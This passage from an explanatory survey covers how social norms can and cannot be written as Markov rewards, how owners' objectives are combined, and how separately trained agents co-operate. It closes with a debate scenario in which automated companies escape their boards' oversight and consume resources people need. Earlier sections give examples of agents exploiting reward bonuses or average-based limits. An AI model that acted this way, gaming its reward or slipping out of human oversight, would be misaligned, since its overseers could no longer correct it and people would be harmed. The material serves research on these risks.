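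The same problem arises for two agents if each earns a reward for its own action and W is the sum. If the agents must both choose action 0 or both choose action 1, then r₁(0) + r₂(0) and r₁(1) + r₂(1) would both have to exceed r₁(0) + r₂(1) and r₁(1) + r₂(0), which is impossible for the same reason. In the corridor, a reward that depends on both robots' actions solves the problem. No similar fix works for the cleaning robot, because its two actions happen at different times and a Markov reward never depends on both.

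### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues asked which tasks a designer can convey through a Markov reward. They considered three ways to specify a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which must all earn the same total, while every other policy earns less
- an ordering of policies from better to worse
- an ordering of *trajectories*, which are records of the states and actions over a fixed number of steps.

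Some tasks of each kind provably have no Markov reward. The first kind is closest to the joint test, since it requires the policies that maximise total reward to be exactly the permitted ones.

They also studied a looser version, in which acceptable policies may earn different totals as long as they all earn more than the unacceptable ones. Suppose the cleaning robot must keep left in at least one ward. A reward of 1 for each left pass satisfies the looser version, but it gives keeping left in both wards a higher total than keeping left in one, and the norm doesn't rank one above the other. Under the strict version, the three acceptable policies must tie. That forces A(left) = A(right) and B(left) = B(right), so the forbidden policy ties with them too. Even the looser version can't express the same-side norm, because the argument about sums doesn't depend on a tie.

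A designer can use algorithms from Abel and colleagues to find a suitable reward, or show that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares them with the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. It then solves a linear programme for the rewards.

They ran this check on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets could not be written as a reward. The share that could be written as one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, which fits the same-side norm, whose two acceptable policies differ in every state. The experiment shows that the failures are not confined to contrived examples, but because real norms are not random sets, it doesn't show how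 often designers will meet them.

Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

Rewards can also fail to express norms about states the agent never reaches. Two policies that differ only in such a state earn the same total reward from the starting state, so the total gives no reason to prefer one over the other. This affects rules about how to respond to a violation. If a robot's partner never stops in the corridor, the total is the same whether or not the robot would have kept right for a stopped partner. A designer can fix this by requiring the right policy to earn the most from every state, not only the starting one, but even then no reward expresses the same-side norm.

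### When must a reward exist?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what someone's preferences must be like for this to be true. They considered preferences between histories, which are records of everything observed and done, and between lotteries over histories. The first four conditions are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms:

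1. *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
2. *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
4. *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

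These guarantee that one can give each history a value u and rank lotteries by the expected value of u. They also guarantee a kind of reward, the amount by which each new event changes u, but it may depend on everything that happened before.

A Markov reward needs a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. Suppose the same event t happens before either of two histories. The condition requires the difference in value between the histories to be multiplied by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward r exists if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions. The value of t followed by a history h is then

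u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Under the fifth condition, an earlier event can shrink or remove a difference in value, but can't reverse it. The same-side norm requires a reversal, because keeping left in the second ward is better than keeping right if the robot kept left in the first ward, but worse if it kept right there.

Norms that set limits can violate independence. Suppose a robot should make as many deliveries as possible, but may block a fire exit at most 0.5 times a day on average. Plan A makes 8 deliveries a day and never blocks the exit. Plan B makes 10 and blocks it once a day. Plan A is better, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose the robot follows its chosen plan on half of all days and stays in its dock on the others. Plan A then averages 4 deliveries a day and B averages 5. B now blocks the exit 0.5 times a day on average, which is within the limit, so B is better. Bowling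 and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints on averages fall outside the reward hypothesis.

The framework also assumes that goals rank policies only by their outcomes. Two policies that always produce the same histories must therefore rank equally, so a duty in a situation that never arises can't be part of the goal. Someone who cares about such duties will reject this assumption, and the theorem doesn't justify it.

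### Objectives that one reward cannot combine

A hospital may score collisions, deliveries and waiting times separately and want one reward that combines them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that a single Markov reward can rank all policies as the combined objective does only if that objective is a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out four common rules:

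| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Strict ranking | Avoid collisions first, and use deliveries only to break ties |
| Best worst case | Raise the total of whichever robot has the lower one |
| Number of targets met | Meet as many of five targets as possible |
| Maximise within a limit | Make the most deliveries while keeping a safety score above a minimum |

No finite weight on collisions lets a weighted sum match, for every pair of policies, a strict ranking that puts avoiding collisions above making deliveries. Suppose each collision subtracts w from the sum and each delivery adds 1, and a risky policy makes 10 more deliveries than a safe one but collides with probability p. The safe policy scores higher only if wp is greater than 10, so w must exceed 1,000 if p is 0.01, and 10 million if p is one in a million. The strict ranking puts the safe policy first however small p is, so w would have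 to grow without limit as p shrinks.

Skalse and Abate use a strict standard: the reward must rank every policy correctly. They chose it because learning systems rarely find the best policy in complex environments, so the ranking of the others matters too. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, the problem is easy. For a policy that fixes one action in each state, the designer can reward that action and nothing else.

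They found two other kinds of goal that Markov rewards usually can't express. One is caution about risk. An agent that maximises expected reward prefers a 50% chance of 11 to a guaranteed 5. If γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can rank all possible trajectories in the same order as the original reward while making large totals count for relatively less, which is how a designer might try to make the agent more cautious.

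The other kind concerns what an agent *could* do, as in "you should always be able to return to the start". For any one environment, a designer can work out which states allow a return and reward the agent for staying in them, but no single reward works in every environment. "Leave room for others to pass" is a norm of this kind, because a robot can violate it even when nobody wants to pass.

Using several rewards at once makes more norms expressible. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, calls a policy acceptable if its total for each reward reaches a set minimum. The same-side norm can take this form. Give the cleaning robot +1 each time it keeps left in the first ward and −1 each time it keeps left in the second. If it starts in the first ward and γ is 0.9, its totals are:

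| | Second ward: left | Second ward: right |
|---|---|---|
| First ward: left | 0.53 | 5.26 |
| First ward: right | −4.74 | 0 |

The two acceptable policies are the only ones with totals between −1 and 1. (The upper limit can be written as a minimum of −1 on a second reward, equal to minus the first.) Miura uses the same idea for the mirror-image case. He proves that it works for every set of acceptable policies without randomisation, provided that no unacceptable policy leads to the same visits and actions as an acceptable one. It needs at most as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies.

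However, the method limits only averages, which a robot can exploit. A robot that tosses a coin to choose its side in each ward has an expected total of 0.26, which is within the limits, even though it changes sides half the time. Adding more limits of this kind won't exclude this robot, because on average it makes the same visits and actions as an equal mixture of the two acceptable policies. It therefore satisfies any limits that both policies satisfy.

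### Taking turns

Skalse and Abate point out that helping whoever has the lower total may require an agent to remember who has received what. For a simple case, suppose two robots take turns on a radio channel that only one can use at a time. Each should use the channel if the other used it last, and otherwise wait.

If the state doesn't record the past, it is the same in every round. Let x be the reward for a round in which only robot 1 uses the channel, and y the reward when only robot 2 does. If robot 1 has just used the channel, letting robot 2 go next must be better than letting robot 1 go again, so y must exceed x. But x must exceed y if robot 2 has just used it, and no fixed x and y can satisfy both requirements. Even if the rewards could be set, the robots couldn't take turns, because a policy that depends only on the current state gives the same instruction every round.

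Adding one fact to the state, namely who used the channel last, solves both problems:

| Last user | Robot 1 should | Robot 2 should |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | wait | use the channel |
| Robot 2 | use the channel | wait |

Each robot now receives 1 for its correct action and 0 for the other action. Adding their rewards separately is no longer a problem because each reward depends on the shared record. A robot earns the maximum every round by complying, whatever the other robot does, so it gains nothing by breaking the norm to reach a different state.

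The record also lets the norm pass the guidance test, since neither robot has to predict the other. The exception is the first round, when nobody has used the channel yet. The robots then face a problem like the one in the corridor, and someone must choose the record's initial entry. The robots also need to keep the same record. If each robot's record shows that the other used the channel last, both transmit at once, and if neither updates its record after a failed transmission, they will keep transmitting at the same time.

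The cleaning robot only needs to remember which side it kept to in the last ward. The norm then becomes a reward of 1 for keeping to that side again, with either side allowed on the first visit. Bowling and colleagues note that in 2022 Abel and others resolved their own two-state example the same way, by constructing a richer state.

### How much must the agents remember?

If the state includes the whole history, a designer can write a reward for any norm whose violations happen at a definite moment. The reward is −1 when a violation happens and 0 otherwise. This is as uninformative as the 1-or-0 function for a single round. It is also impractical, because with four possible joint actions per round, 20 rounds produce about 1.1 trillion histories. The useful question is how little of the history the agents need to remember for a reward to express the norm.

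*Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) studies this question for norms that forbid certain joint actions. A *static* norm forbids the same joint actions whenever a given state recurs. What a *dynamic* norm forbids also depends on a *normative state*, a record that changes as events unfold.

Suppose a supplier makes one item at a time and two customers keep asking for one. When both are waiting, a static norm can forbid serving the first, forbid serving the second, or forbid neither. The first two norms leave one customer unserved forever, and the third allows this to happen. A dynamic norm can instead use a counter that tracks whose turn it is and advances each round, or a queue that serves customers in the order they asked. Either guarantees that every request is eventually met.

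No single round definitely violates the norm "every request is eventually met", because a customer who has waited a thousand rounds might still be served in the next one. The counter replaces this norm with a stricter rule that one can check every round. Huang and colleagues treat their norms as hard constraints, but a designer could instead add the normative state to the ordinary state and penalise forbidden actions.

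The number of normative states can grow quickly. With ten suppliers and ten customers, the suppliers' counters have 10¹⁰ possible combinations. Each supplier only needs to keep its own counter, though, which has ten values. A queue needs more memory than a counter. If each of the ten customers can appear in it at most once, one supplier's queue has 9,864,101 possible contents.

According to Huang and colleagues, the norm needs exponentially many normative states in the worst case. They also proved that deciding whether any dynamic norm can achieve a given goal is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. The corresponding problem for static norms is NP-complete, so it is probably hard too, but no harder than many scheduling problems that engineers routinely tackle.

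Memory also makes norms harder for newcomers to learn. If every customer asks for an item whenever possible, a counter and a queue can serve them in the same order, so a new customer can't tell by watching which rule applies. In one version of the example, a newcomer can find out by canceling a request and asking again, because the two rules then treat the newcomer differently.

### Potential functions over time

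Memory helps a reward describe the right joint behaviour, but agents with different rewards may still pull against each other. The potential functions used for a single round have a counterpart for this case. Let Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) be agent i's expected total reward when it follows policy πᵢ and the others follow π₋ᵢ. The agents are in a *Markov potential game* if, for each starting state, there is a function Φ such that

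Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent and every change of policy. Whenever one agent changes its policy, Φ then changes by exactly as much as that agent's expected total.

A game played over time can lack a potential even when each of its states, taken separately, has one. Suppose the hospital's security robot and a courier's robot each choose left or right today and receive nothing. Tomorrow, when neither has a choice to make, the security robot receives 1 if they matched and the courier's robot receives 1 if they didn't. Neither robot can affect its immediate reward in any state, so any constant function is a potential for each state on its own. But over the two days the robots are playing matching pennies, which has no potential. The conflict arises entirely from how today's actions affect tomorrow's state.

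Conversely, the whole game can have a potential even when one of its states does not. Matching pennies has no potential, but if the robots play it today and tomorrow's rewards exactly cancel today's gains and losses, their totals are always zero, so the whole game has one.

A Markov game is a Markov potential game if all the agents receive the same reward, or if every state has an exact potential and the agents' actions don't affect which states come next.

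In 2021, Stefanos Leonardos and colleagues proved that agents in such games can learn without a coordinator. All the agents repeatedly make small changes to their own policies, each in the direction that most increases its own total. They reach policies from which no agent can gain more than ε by changing alone. The number of steps needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many steps. Small steps avoid the overshooting that kept the corridor robots colliding when both switched sides at once. But the result guarantees only an approximate equilibrium, which may be the slow pattern even when a better one exists.

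Few real systems will meet the definition exactly. In 2023, Xin Guo and colleagues introduced *Markov α-potential games*, in which, when one agent changes its policy, the resulting changes in Φ and in that agent's total may differ by up to α. They showed that every game with finitely many states and actions is a Markov α-potential game for some α. They also showed that if the agents maximise Φ, none can gain more than α by changing its policy alone.

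The guarantee is useful only when α is small compared with what a robot can win. In the two-day example without discounting, four changes of policy bring the robots back to where they started, and each change gains 1 for the robot that makes it. Φ returns to its starting value, so on at least one step its change must differ from the robot's gain by at least 1. So α is 1, which is the most a robot can win, and the guarantee is trivial.

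### Learning a norm from punishment

In all of these cases, a designer knows the norm and looks for a reward that expresses it. Researchers have also built agents that learn norms from one another. An early example is *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), in which agents could punish each other with a "zapping" beam. Zapping another agent counted as disapproval, and passing up a chance to zap one counted as approval. All the agents could see every such decision, but not one another's rewards or policies.

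Each agent learned a classifier that predicted whether the group would approve of what another agent was doing. Each agent also had a built-in motive to punish behavior that the group would punish. In two games where an agent could gain by leaving the work to others, groups of these agents developed norms that reduced free-riding and raised the average reward.

The designers gave the agents a motive to punish what the group punishes, but didn't specify what that should be. Chance patterns in early play grew stronger as more agents joined in, so the same motive could support different norms, including unhelpful ones. A norm learned this way therefore depends on both the group's history and its members' objectives.

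Enforcing these norms would normally require memory, because they concerned past behaviour. In the games that Vinitsky and colleagues used, agents changed colour according to what they had recently done, so the relevant behaviour was visible without memory. A designer who wants agents to enforce a norm about past actions may be able to give each agent a similar visible record.

### Inferring a norm from what others do

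Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems*, built agents that learn norms by watching others, without any punishment. Each agent assumes that everyone follows the same norms, although it may not know what they are. It estimates the probability of each possible norm from the others' behaviour and then maximises

its own reward − Σ (probability that the norm holds) × (cost of violating it),

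where the sum covers the norms that its behaviour has violated. For example, suppose an apple is worth 1 to an agent and taking it would violate a possible norm with a cost of 2. The agent should take the apple if it thinks there is a 40% chance that the norm holds, because the expected cost is only 0.8. If the chance is 60%, the expected cost is 1.2, so it should leave the apple alone. (In the experiments, agents used simpler approximations, such as following any norm that seemed likely enough.)

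Oldenburg and Tan describe beliefs about norms as a correlating device. Agents that believe in the same norms make related predictions about one another and can use those norms to coordinate, as drivers use a traffic light.

The experiment used a simulated orchard beside a river that had to be kept clean for the apples to grow. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as "clean the river when it is more than 30% polluted", and a newcomer considered 68 possible norms. After 300 steps, the newcomer had accepted an average of 83% of the real norms with at least 95% confidence, whereas earlier methods that learned by trial and error had needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real, which is about four real norms and nine false ones.

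Some of the newcomer's mistakes arose because the experienced agents followed the norms. They kept the river clean, so the newcomer never saw anyone move when it was more than 55% polluted, and sometimes concluded that moving at those levels was forbidden. An observer can learn little from behaviour alone about what a norm requires in situations that compliance prevents, just as a total reward can't express duties in states that an agent never reaches.

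When the experienced agents followed all five norms, the group's total reward kept rising and few orchards dried up, whereas without norms many did. But the norms didn't always persist when newcomers replaced older agents. A ban on overpicking persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, while duties attached to particular roles, such as cleaning, could disappear even when agents lived for 600. Few agents held each role, so newcomers had fewer examples to learn from.

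Agents that started with no shared norms also came to agree on some, many of which served no purpose. The method can therefore stabilise useless or harmful norms as well as useful ones. If all the agents believe in the same norms and the penalty for violating them is large enough, no agent has a reason to deviate, whatever the norms are. The agents still have different objectives, because the penalty for breaking a shared norm is subtracted from each agent's own reward.

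Oldenburg and Tan suggested that language models could make the approach more practical by judging whether behaviour complies with a norm written in ordinary language. Researchers have since begun giving written norms directly to language-model agents. In 2026, for example, Hayler and colleagues gave agents principles for coordinating with strangers. With this method, the designer doesn't have to choose a numerical penalty for each violation, but has no guarantee that the agent will weigh the norms correctly.

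### Ranking the norms for a single learner

*Restraining bolts*, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019, add rules to an agent that is already learning a task. The agent receives its usual rewards, plus a bonus whenever it satisfies a rule written in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "this must always hold". The method tracks the relevant history, so it can handle rules that no Markov reward on the original states can express.

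Bonuses cause problems when a rule is conditional. Two of the researchers who later revised the method explain why in AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025). Under the rule "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop", an agent logically complies whenever there are no pedestrians, so it can collect bonuses by doing nothing. Suppose a delivery takes 10 steps, earns 10 and ends the run, and the bonus is 1 per step. Delivering earns 20, but idling for 100 steps earns 100. A smaller bonus might stop the idling but be too weak to make the agent obey the rule. In 2024, Emery Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni and Radu Florin Tulcan showed that in some situations no choice of bonuses avoids both problems.

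Their *normative restraining bolts* penalise violations instead. The idle agent now earns nothing and the one that delivers earns 10. The designer can also set separate penalties for breaking a primary duty and for breaking a fallback duty that applies once the first is broken. For example, a car should stay 10 metres from the vehicle behind it, but if that vehicle is already closer, the car should slow down to leave more space in front.

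The designer still had to find the right penalties by trial and error, and conflicts between norms made this harder. With the same researchers' *ordered normative restraining bolts* (2025), the designer ranks the norms instead. An algorithm then calculates penalties large enough that an agent will violate the norms as little as possible if it learns the best policy, with higher-ranked norms taking priority. The designer can also switch individual norms on and off.

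In a test on a grid, an agent collected resources and had two duties, to avoid dangerous areas and to reach a market by a deadline. The second duty ranked higher. The agent entered a dangerous area once, because that was the only way out of the starting area. Later it took a safe route, even though a dangerous one would have let it collect more resources.

This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that a single reward can't reproduce a strict ranking. Their proof requires the reward to rank every policy correctly, whereas the bolts only need the best policy to respect the ranking, which large enough penalties can ensure. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent that stops learning before it finds the best policy.

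It also does not settle what happens when several agents learn at once. If one robot must match a second robot's action, and the second must act differently from the first, no penalties can make both comply.

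## Can there be one objective when the people behind the agents disagree?

When agents have different owners, as the hospital's robot and the courier firm's do, a single W has to combine the owners' wishes. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that seems to show how to do this.

### Harsanyi's case for a weighted sum

The theorem, which *Measure of Morality* (2025) sets out formally, has three main premises:

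1. Each person ranks lotteries over outcomes by the expected value of a utility function, uᵢ.
2. The group's ranking works the same way, with W as its utility function.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. Economists call this *Pareto indifference*.

It follows that W is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c.

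By the third premise, two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utilities must have the same W, so W depends only on those expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries half and half averages everyone's expected utilities, and by the second premise it also averages W. W must therefore be a weighted sum of the expected utilities plus a constant, because no other function averages this way for every possible mixture.

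Suppose plan A gives the hospital a utility of 1 and the courier firm 0, plan B does the reverse, and plan C gives each ½. Both owners are indifferent between C and a coin toss between A and B, so W for C must be the average of W for A and W for B. If W were the lower of the two utilities, it would be ½ for C but 0 for both A and B, which average to 0, so this W breaks one of the premises.

The second premise is the most disputed. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that if A and B are equally good for the group, the premise implies that a coin toss between them is no better than choosing A, although the toss seems fairer. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that if people care about having a fair chance, a description of the outcome should include whether they had one.

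The premises need not hold exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if the group departs only slightly from what everyone agrees on, W is still close to a weighted sum. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, but *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives a new proof and derives equal weights from further conditions.

Without such conditions, the theorem doesn't fix the weights. Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. Excluding them requires that the group also prefer any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody. That still doesn't determine how much each person counts, because the units of utility are arbitrary. If the courier firm multiplies all its utilities by ten, its preferences stay the same, but its influence on W grows tenfold unless someone divides its weight by ten. The owners can therefore accept Harsanyi's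 theorem and still disagree about whose robot should go first.

### When the principals expect different things

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the theorem also assumes everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose two principals jointly own a robot, and full control of it is worth 1 to each. Before a coin toss, the first thinks the probability of heads is 0.9, and the second thinks it is 0.1. If they agree that the first will control the robot after heads and the second after tails, each expects a value of 0.9.

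A sum with fixed weights does not single out this deal. If the first principal has weight w and the second has 1 − w, giving the first control scores w whichever way the coin lands, and giving the second control scores 1 − w. The first therefore always gets control if w is above one half, and the second if it is below. If w is exactly one half, every arrangement ties, including the reverse deal, from which each principal expects only 0.1. Choosing a shared probability of heads doesn't help, because the two expected shares add up to 1.8 only when the principals disagree, and under any one probability they add up to 1.

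*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives an example in which fixed weights can't produce such a deal. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If Alice gets the cake when it looks red and Bob gets it when it looks green, each expects 27, compared with 20 from splitting it. But if the robot gives Alice's values weight r and Bob's weight 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. The robot would give Alice the cake only if r were at least ⅔ and give it to Bob only if r were at most ⅓, so no fixed r allows both.

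In *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), the same result appears with a cake that really is red or green. Both papers consider policies that are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. They prove that such a policy must do two things:

- judge how well an action serves each principal by that principal's own beliefs
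- multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that the principal had given to what the robot has since observed.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. If the cake looks red, their weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets it. If each were only 60% sure of their prediction, giving Alice the cake would score 18, so the robot would split it for 20 instead. Both would prefer this, because each would expect only 18 from betting the cake.

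A single objective still exists here, but it scores whole policies instead of outcomes. It is the weighted sum of the principals' expected values for a policy, with fixed weights and each expected value calculated from that principal's own probabilities before the robot sees the cake. With equal weights, the deal scores 27 and always splitting scores 20. The weights appear to shift only when we look at what the chosen policy does after the robot has seen some of the evidence. When the principals share the same beliefs, the weights never shift, and the objective reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

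The shifts can become extreme. If Alice thinks each toss of a coin has a 60% chance of heads and Bob thinks it has a 40% chance, every head multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 1.5 and every tail divides it by 1.5. After ten more heads than tails, her relative weight has grown about 58-fold. Critch stresses that the argument doesn't assume better predictors deserve more influence. If the policy didn't shift the weights this way, the principals would be passing up a deal that both preferred.

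It is less clear whether they should want such a deal. Alice and Bob both approve of it, but only because they disagree about the facts, and at least one of them is badly wrong. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity* and argued that it carries less moral weight than ordinary agreement. The loser may also want to abandon the deal after seeing the evidence, and Critch and Russell note that its benefits depend on both principals continuing to honour it.

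The result also requires the principals to know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she should treat his opinion as information and perhaps change her own. Critch lists other problems the theorem leaves open. A policy that serves only Alice is Pareto-optimal, but Bob wouldn't accept it if he could do better alone. Each principal may also gain by exaggerating, for example by claiming to have a better alternative to the deal than they do.

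Robots that share the objective may still weight Alice and Bob differently from one another, because the weights depend on what each robot has observed. This can happen even when every robot follows the agreed policy correctly.

Differences in patience shift the weights too. Suppose two principals start with equal weights, but one discounts rewards by a factor of 0.5 per step and the other by 0.9. After five steps, the impatient principal's share of the total weight falls from 50% to about 5%. A robot that follows the original plan must therefore track how much time has passed, which is why the combined reward isn't Markov.

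### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Suppose two companies train their agents separately, and each company is trying to be fair to both. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, showed that these agents can still fail to co-operate. One of their examples is a variant of a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two agents benefit only if they choose the same concert:

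| | Second chooses Bach | Second chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Maximising the total payoff favours "Both Bach", with 5 against 4. Maximising the lower payoff favours "Both Stravinsky", with 2 against 1. Maximising the product of the two payoffs favours tossing a shared coin to choose the concert, which gives the agents 3 and 1.5 on average. All three standards are impartial, because swapping the agents' names would not change the result. But if the first agent maximises the total and the second maximises the lower payoff, they choose different concerts and both get nothing.

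This problem doesn't arise if the game is symmetric. With payoffs of 3 and 2 for Bach, and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, every impartial standard allows the agents to toss a fair coin.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents with small neural networks on a repeated version of the concert game and on a game played on a grid. In the grid game, the agents had to move onto some coins together to collect them, while other coins could be collected by only one of the agents. Always collecting the shared coins produced the highest total, but one agent gained more from them. A welfare function that penalised inequality therefore allowed the other agent to take some of the coins only it could collect as compensation.

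Each agent learned a policy that maximised its welfare function, along with a way to punish a partner who deviated from that policy. The researchers scored the results so that 0 meant a complete breakdown of co-operation and 1 meant the best possible result by at least one of the welfare functions. These were the scores in the grid game, where "total" means the sum of the payoffs and "equality" means the function that penalises inequality:

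| First agent's welfare function | Second: total | Second: equality | Second: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Disagreement was very harmful in one pairing (0.12) but harmless in the reverse one (0.92), probably because trouble begins only when an agent takes compensation that its partner doesn't recognise. Agents in this game sometimes mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for selfishness and punished it. By contrast, separately trained agents usually succeeded in two games with a single obvious way to co-operate, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

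The agents that accept either standard follow what Stastny and colleagues call *norm-adaptive* policies. Before punishing a partner, such an agent checks whether the partner's behaviour fits another welfare function on its list. If it does, the agent picks again at random from the list. In the worst pairing, making the second agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the first flexible raised it to 0.91.

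However, a flexible agent is easy to exploit, because a partner that accepts only one standard will always get its way. If two flexible agents settle on each concert half the time, and we ignore the time they take to settle, the companies face this choice when they design their agents:

| | Second accepts either | Second insists on equality |
|---|---|---|
| First accepts either | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
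| First insists on the total | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each company does better by insisting if the other is flexible, and by being flexible if the other insists. Deciding how flexible to be is therefore another bargaining problem, and both companies may insist. The experiments also assumed that each agent knew the other's rewards, which rival companies might not disclose.

### Why alignment and co-operation are separate

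An agent is *aligned* with its principal to the extent that the two have the same preferences. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, asked how much alignment helps the principals when each delegates its decisions to one agent. In their main example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a coast road. The motorway is worth 6 and the coast road 2, but each car loses 3 if both take the motorway, or 2 if both take the coast road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they took different roads, they would average 4.

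This loss can happen even if both cars pursue exactly what their passengers want. A second kind of failure occurs when a passenger would prefer the scenic route but the car is pursuing a different goal, and co-operation between the cars will not fix it.

The loss from poor co-operation can be almost total. Suppose a courier who withholds its map still gains 1, but the other courier now loses 99 instead of 2. Perfectly aligned and rational agents both withhold, and each gets −98, although both would get 0 by sharing. The average payoff would be 1 if both couriers could get their favourite outcome at once, and −99 if both got their worst. By withholding instead of sharing, the agents therefore lose 98% of that range. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the share lost can be as close to 100% as one likes, even when the game has only one equilibrium.

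Their main result is an upper limit on what the principals lose. Let P be the principals' average payoff, P* the highest average they could have had, and n the number of principals. Then, with some symbols renamed,

P* − P ≤ (4K/n) Σ mᵢ(1 − alignmentᵢ) + r[(A₀ − A₁) + (1 − C)(A* − A₀)] + R.

The terms on the right measure different problems:

- The first measures misalignment. Alignment runs from 0 (opposite preferences) to 1 (identical preferences), mᵢ is the strength of principal i's preferences, and K depends on how one measures the distance between preferences.
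- A₀ − A₁ measures mistakes. A₀ is the agents' average payoff in their worst equilibrium, and A₁ is the lowest average they might get given how far each falls short of a best response.
- (1 − C)(A* − A₀) measures poor co-operation. A* is the agents' highest possible average, and C runs from 0 to 1 according to how much of the gap between A₀ and A* they manage to gain.
- The factor r converts the agents' payoffs to the principals' scale. R corrects for differences in scale between one agent and another.

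For the couriers, R, C and the first two terms are 0 and r is 1, so the limit is 0 − (−98) = 98, which is exactly what they lose.

R matters because the scales of the agents' payoffs can act as hidden Harsanyi weights. Suppose plan X gives the two principals 2 and 0, and plan Y gives them 0 and 3. The first agent's payoffs equal its principal's, and the second's are half its principal's, so each agent ranks every plan exactly as its principal does. But if the agents co-operate perfectly to maximise their own total, they choose X, which gives them 2, over Y, which gives them 1.5. The principals then get a total of 2, when Y would have given them 3. Perfect alignment and perfect co-operation guarantee only that no other plan would help one principal without hurting the other.

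The four measures in the paper (alignment with principals, individual competence, similarity between the agents' preferences, and co-operation) can vary independently. For any fixed values of three, there is a game in which the fourth takes any value from 0 to 1. In simulations of small random games, the principals' average payoff rose with each measure. The limit became less precise in larger games, and with limited data, the agents' alignment was much easier to estimate than their ability to co-operate.

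### Could aligned agents work out co-operation themselves?

These results leave open whether designers have to solve both problems. If agents are capable and want what their principals want, the agents might solve the second problem themselves. The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch debated this in 2021.

Critch had described a future in which companies automate their management to keep up with competitors. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, and their boards gradually lose track of what the companies are doing. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. Competition pushes all of the systems to produce more, so this can happen without any of them rebelling.

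Christiano replied that the systems in this story seemed misaligned in the ordinary way. An automated chief executive that wanted what its shareholders wanted could compete just as hard and then spend the proceeds on them. If things were going badly for everyone, it could explain this to the board and seek an agreement with the other companies, which would want one too. He also thought protecting human interests would cost a company very little in the long run.

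Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, argued that aligned systems could take over designing co-operative ones. She suggested that even unco-operative systems would have reason to make themselves co-operative if they thought there was a small chance that others would do the same. A small chance could be enough because a program like CliqueBot, which co-operates only with copies of itself, loses nothing when it meets a program that never co-operates.

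Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and small imperfections can add up over a very large number of decisions. A board might also tell its system to act too quickly for regular consultation, because rival boards were doing the same. The system would be following its instructions, but all the boards would wish everyone had slowed down. He agreed that protecting human interests would take few resources in the long run, but thought ignoring them could give a company a decisive advantage early on.

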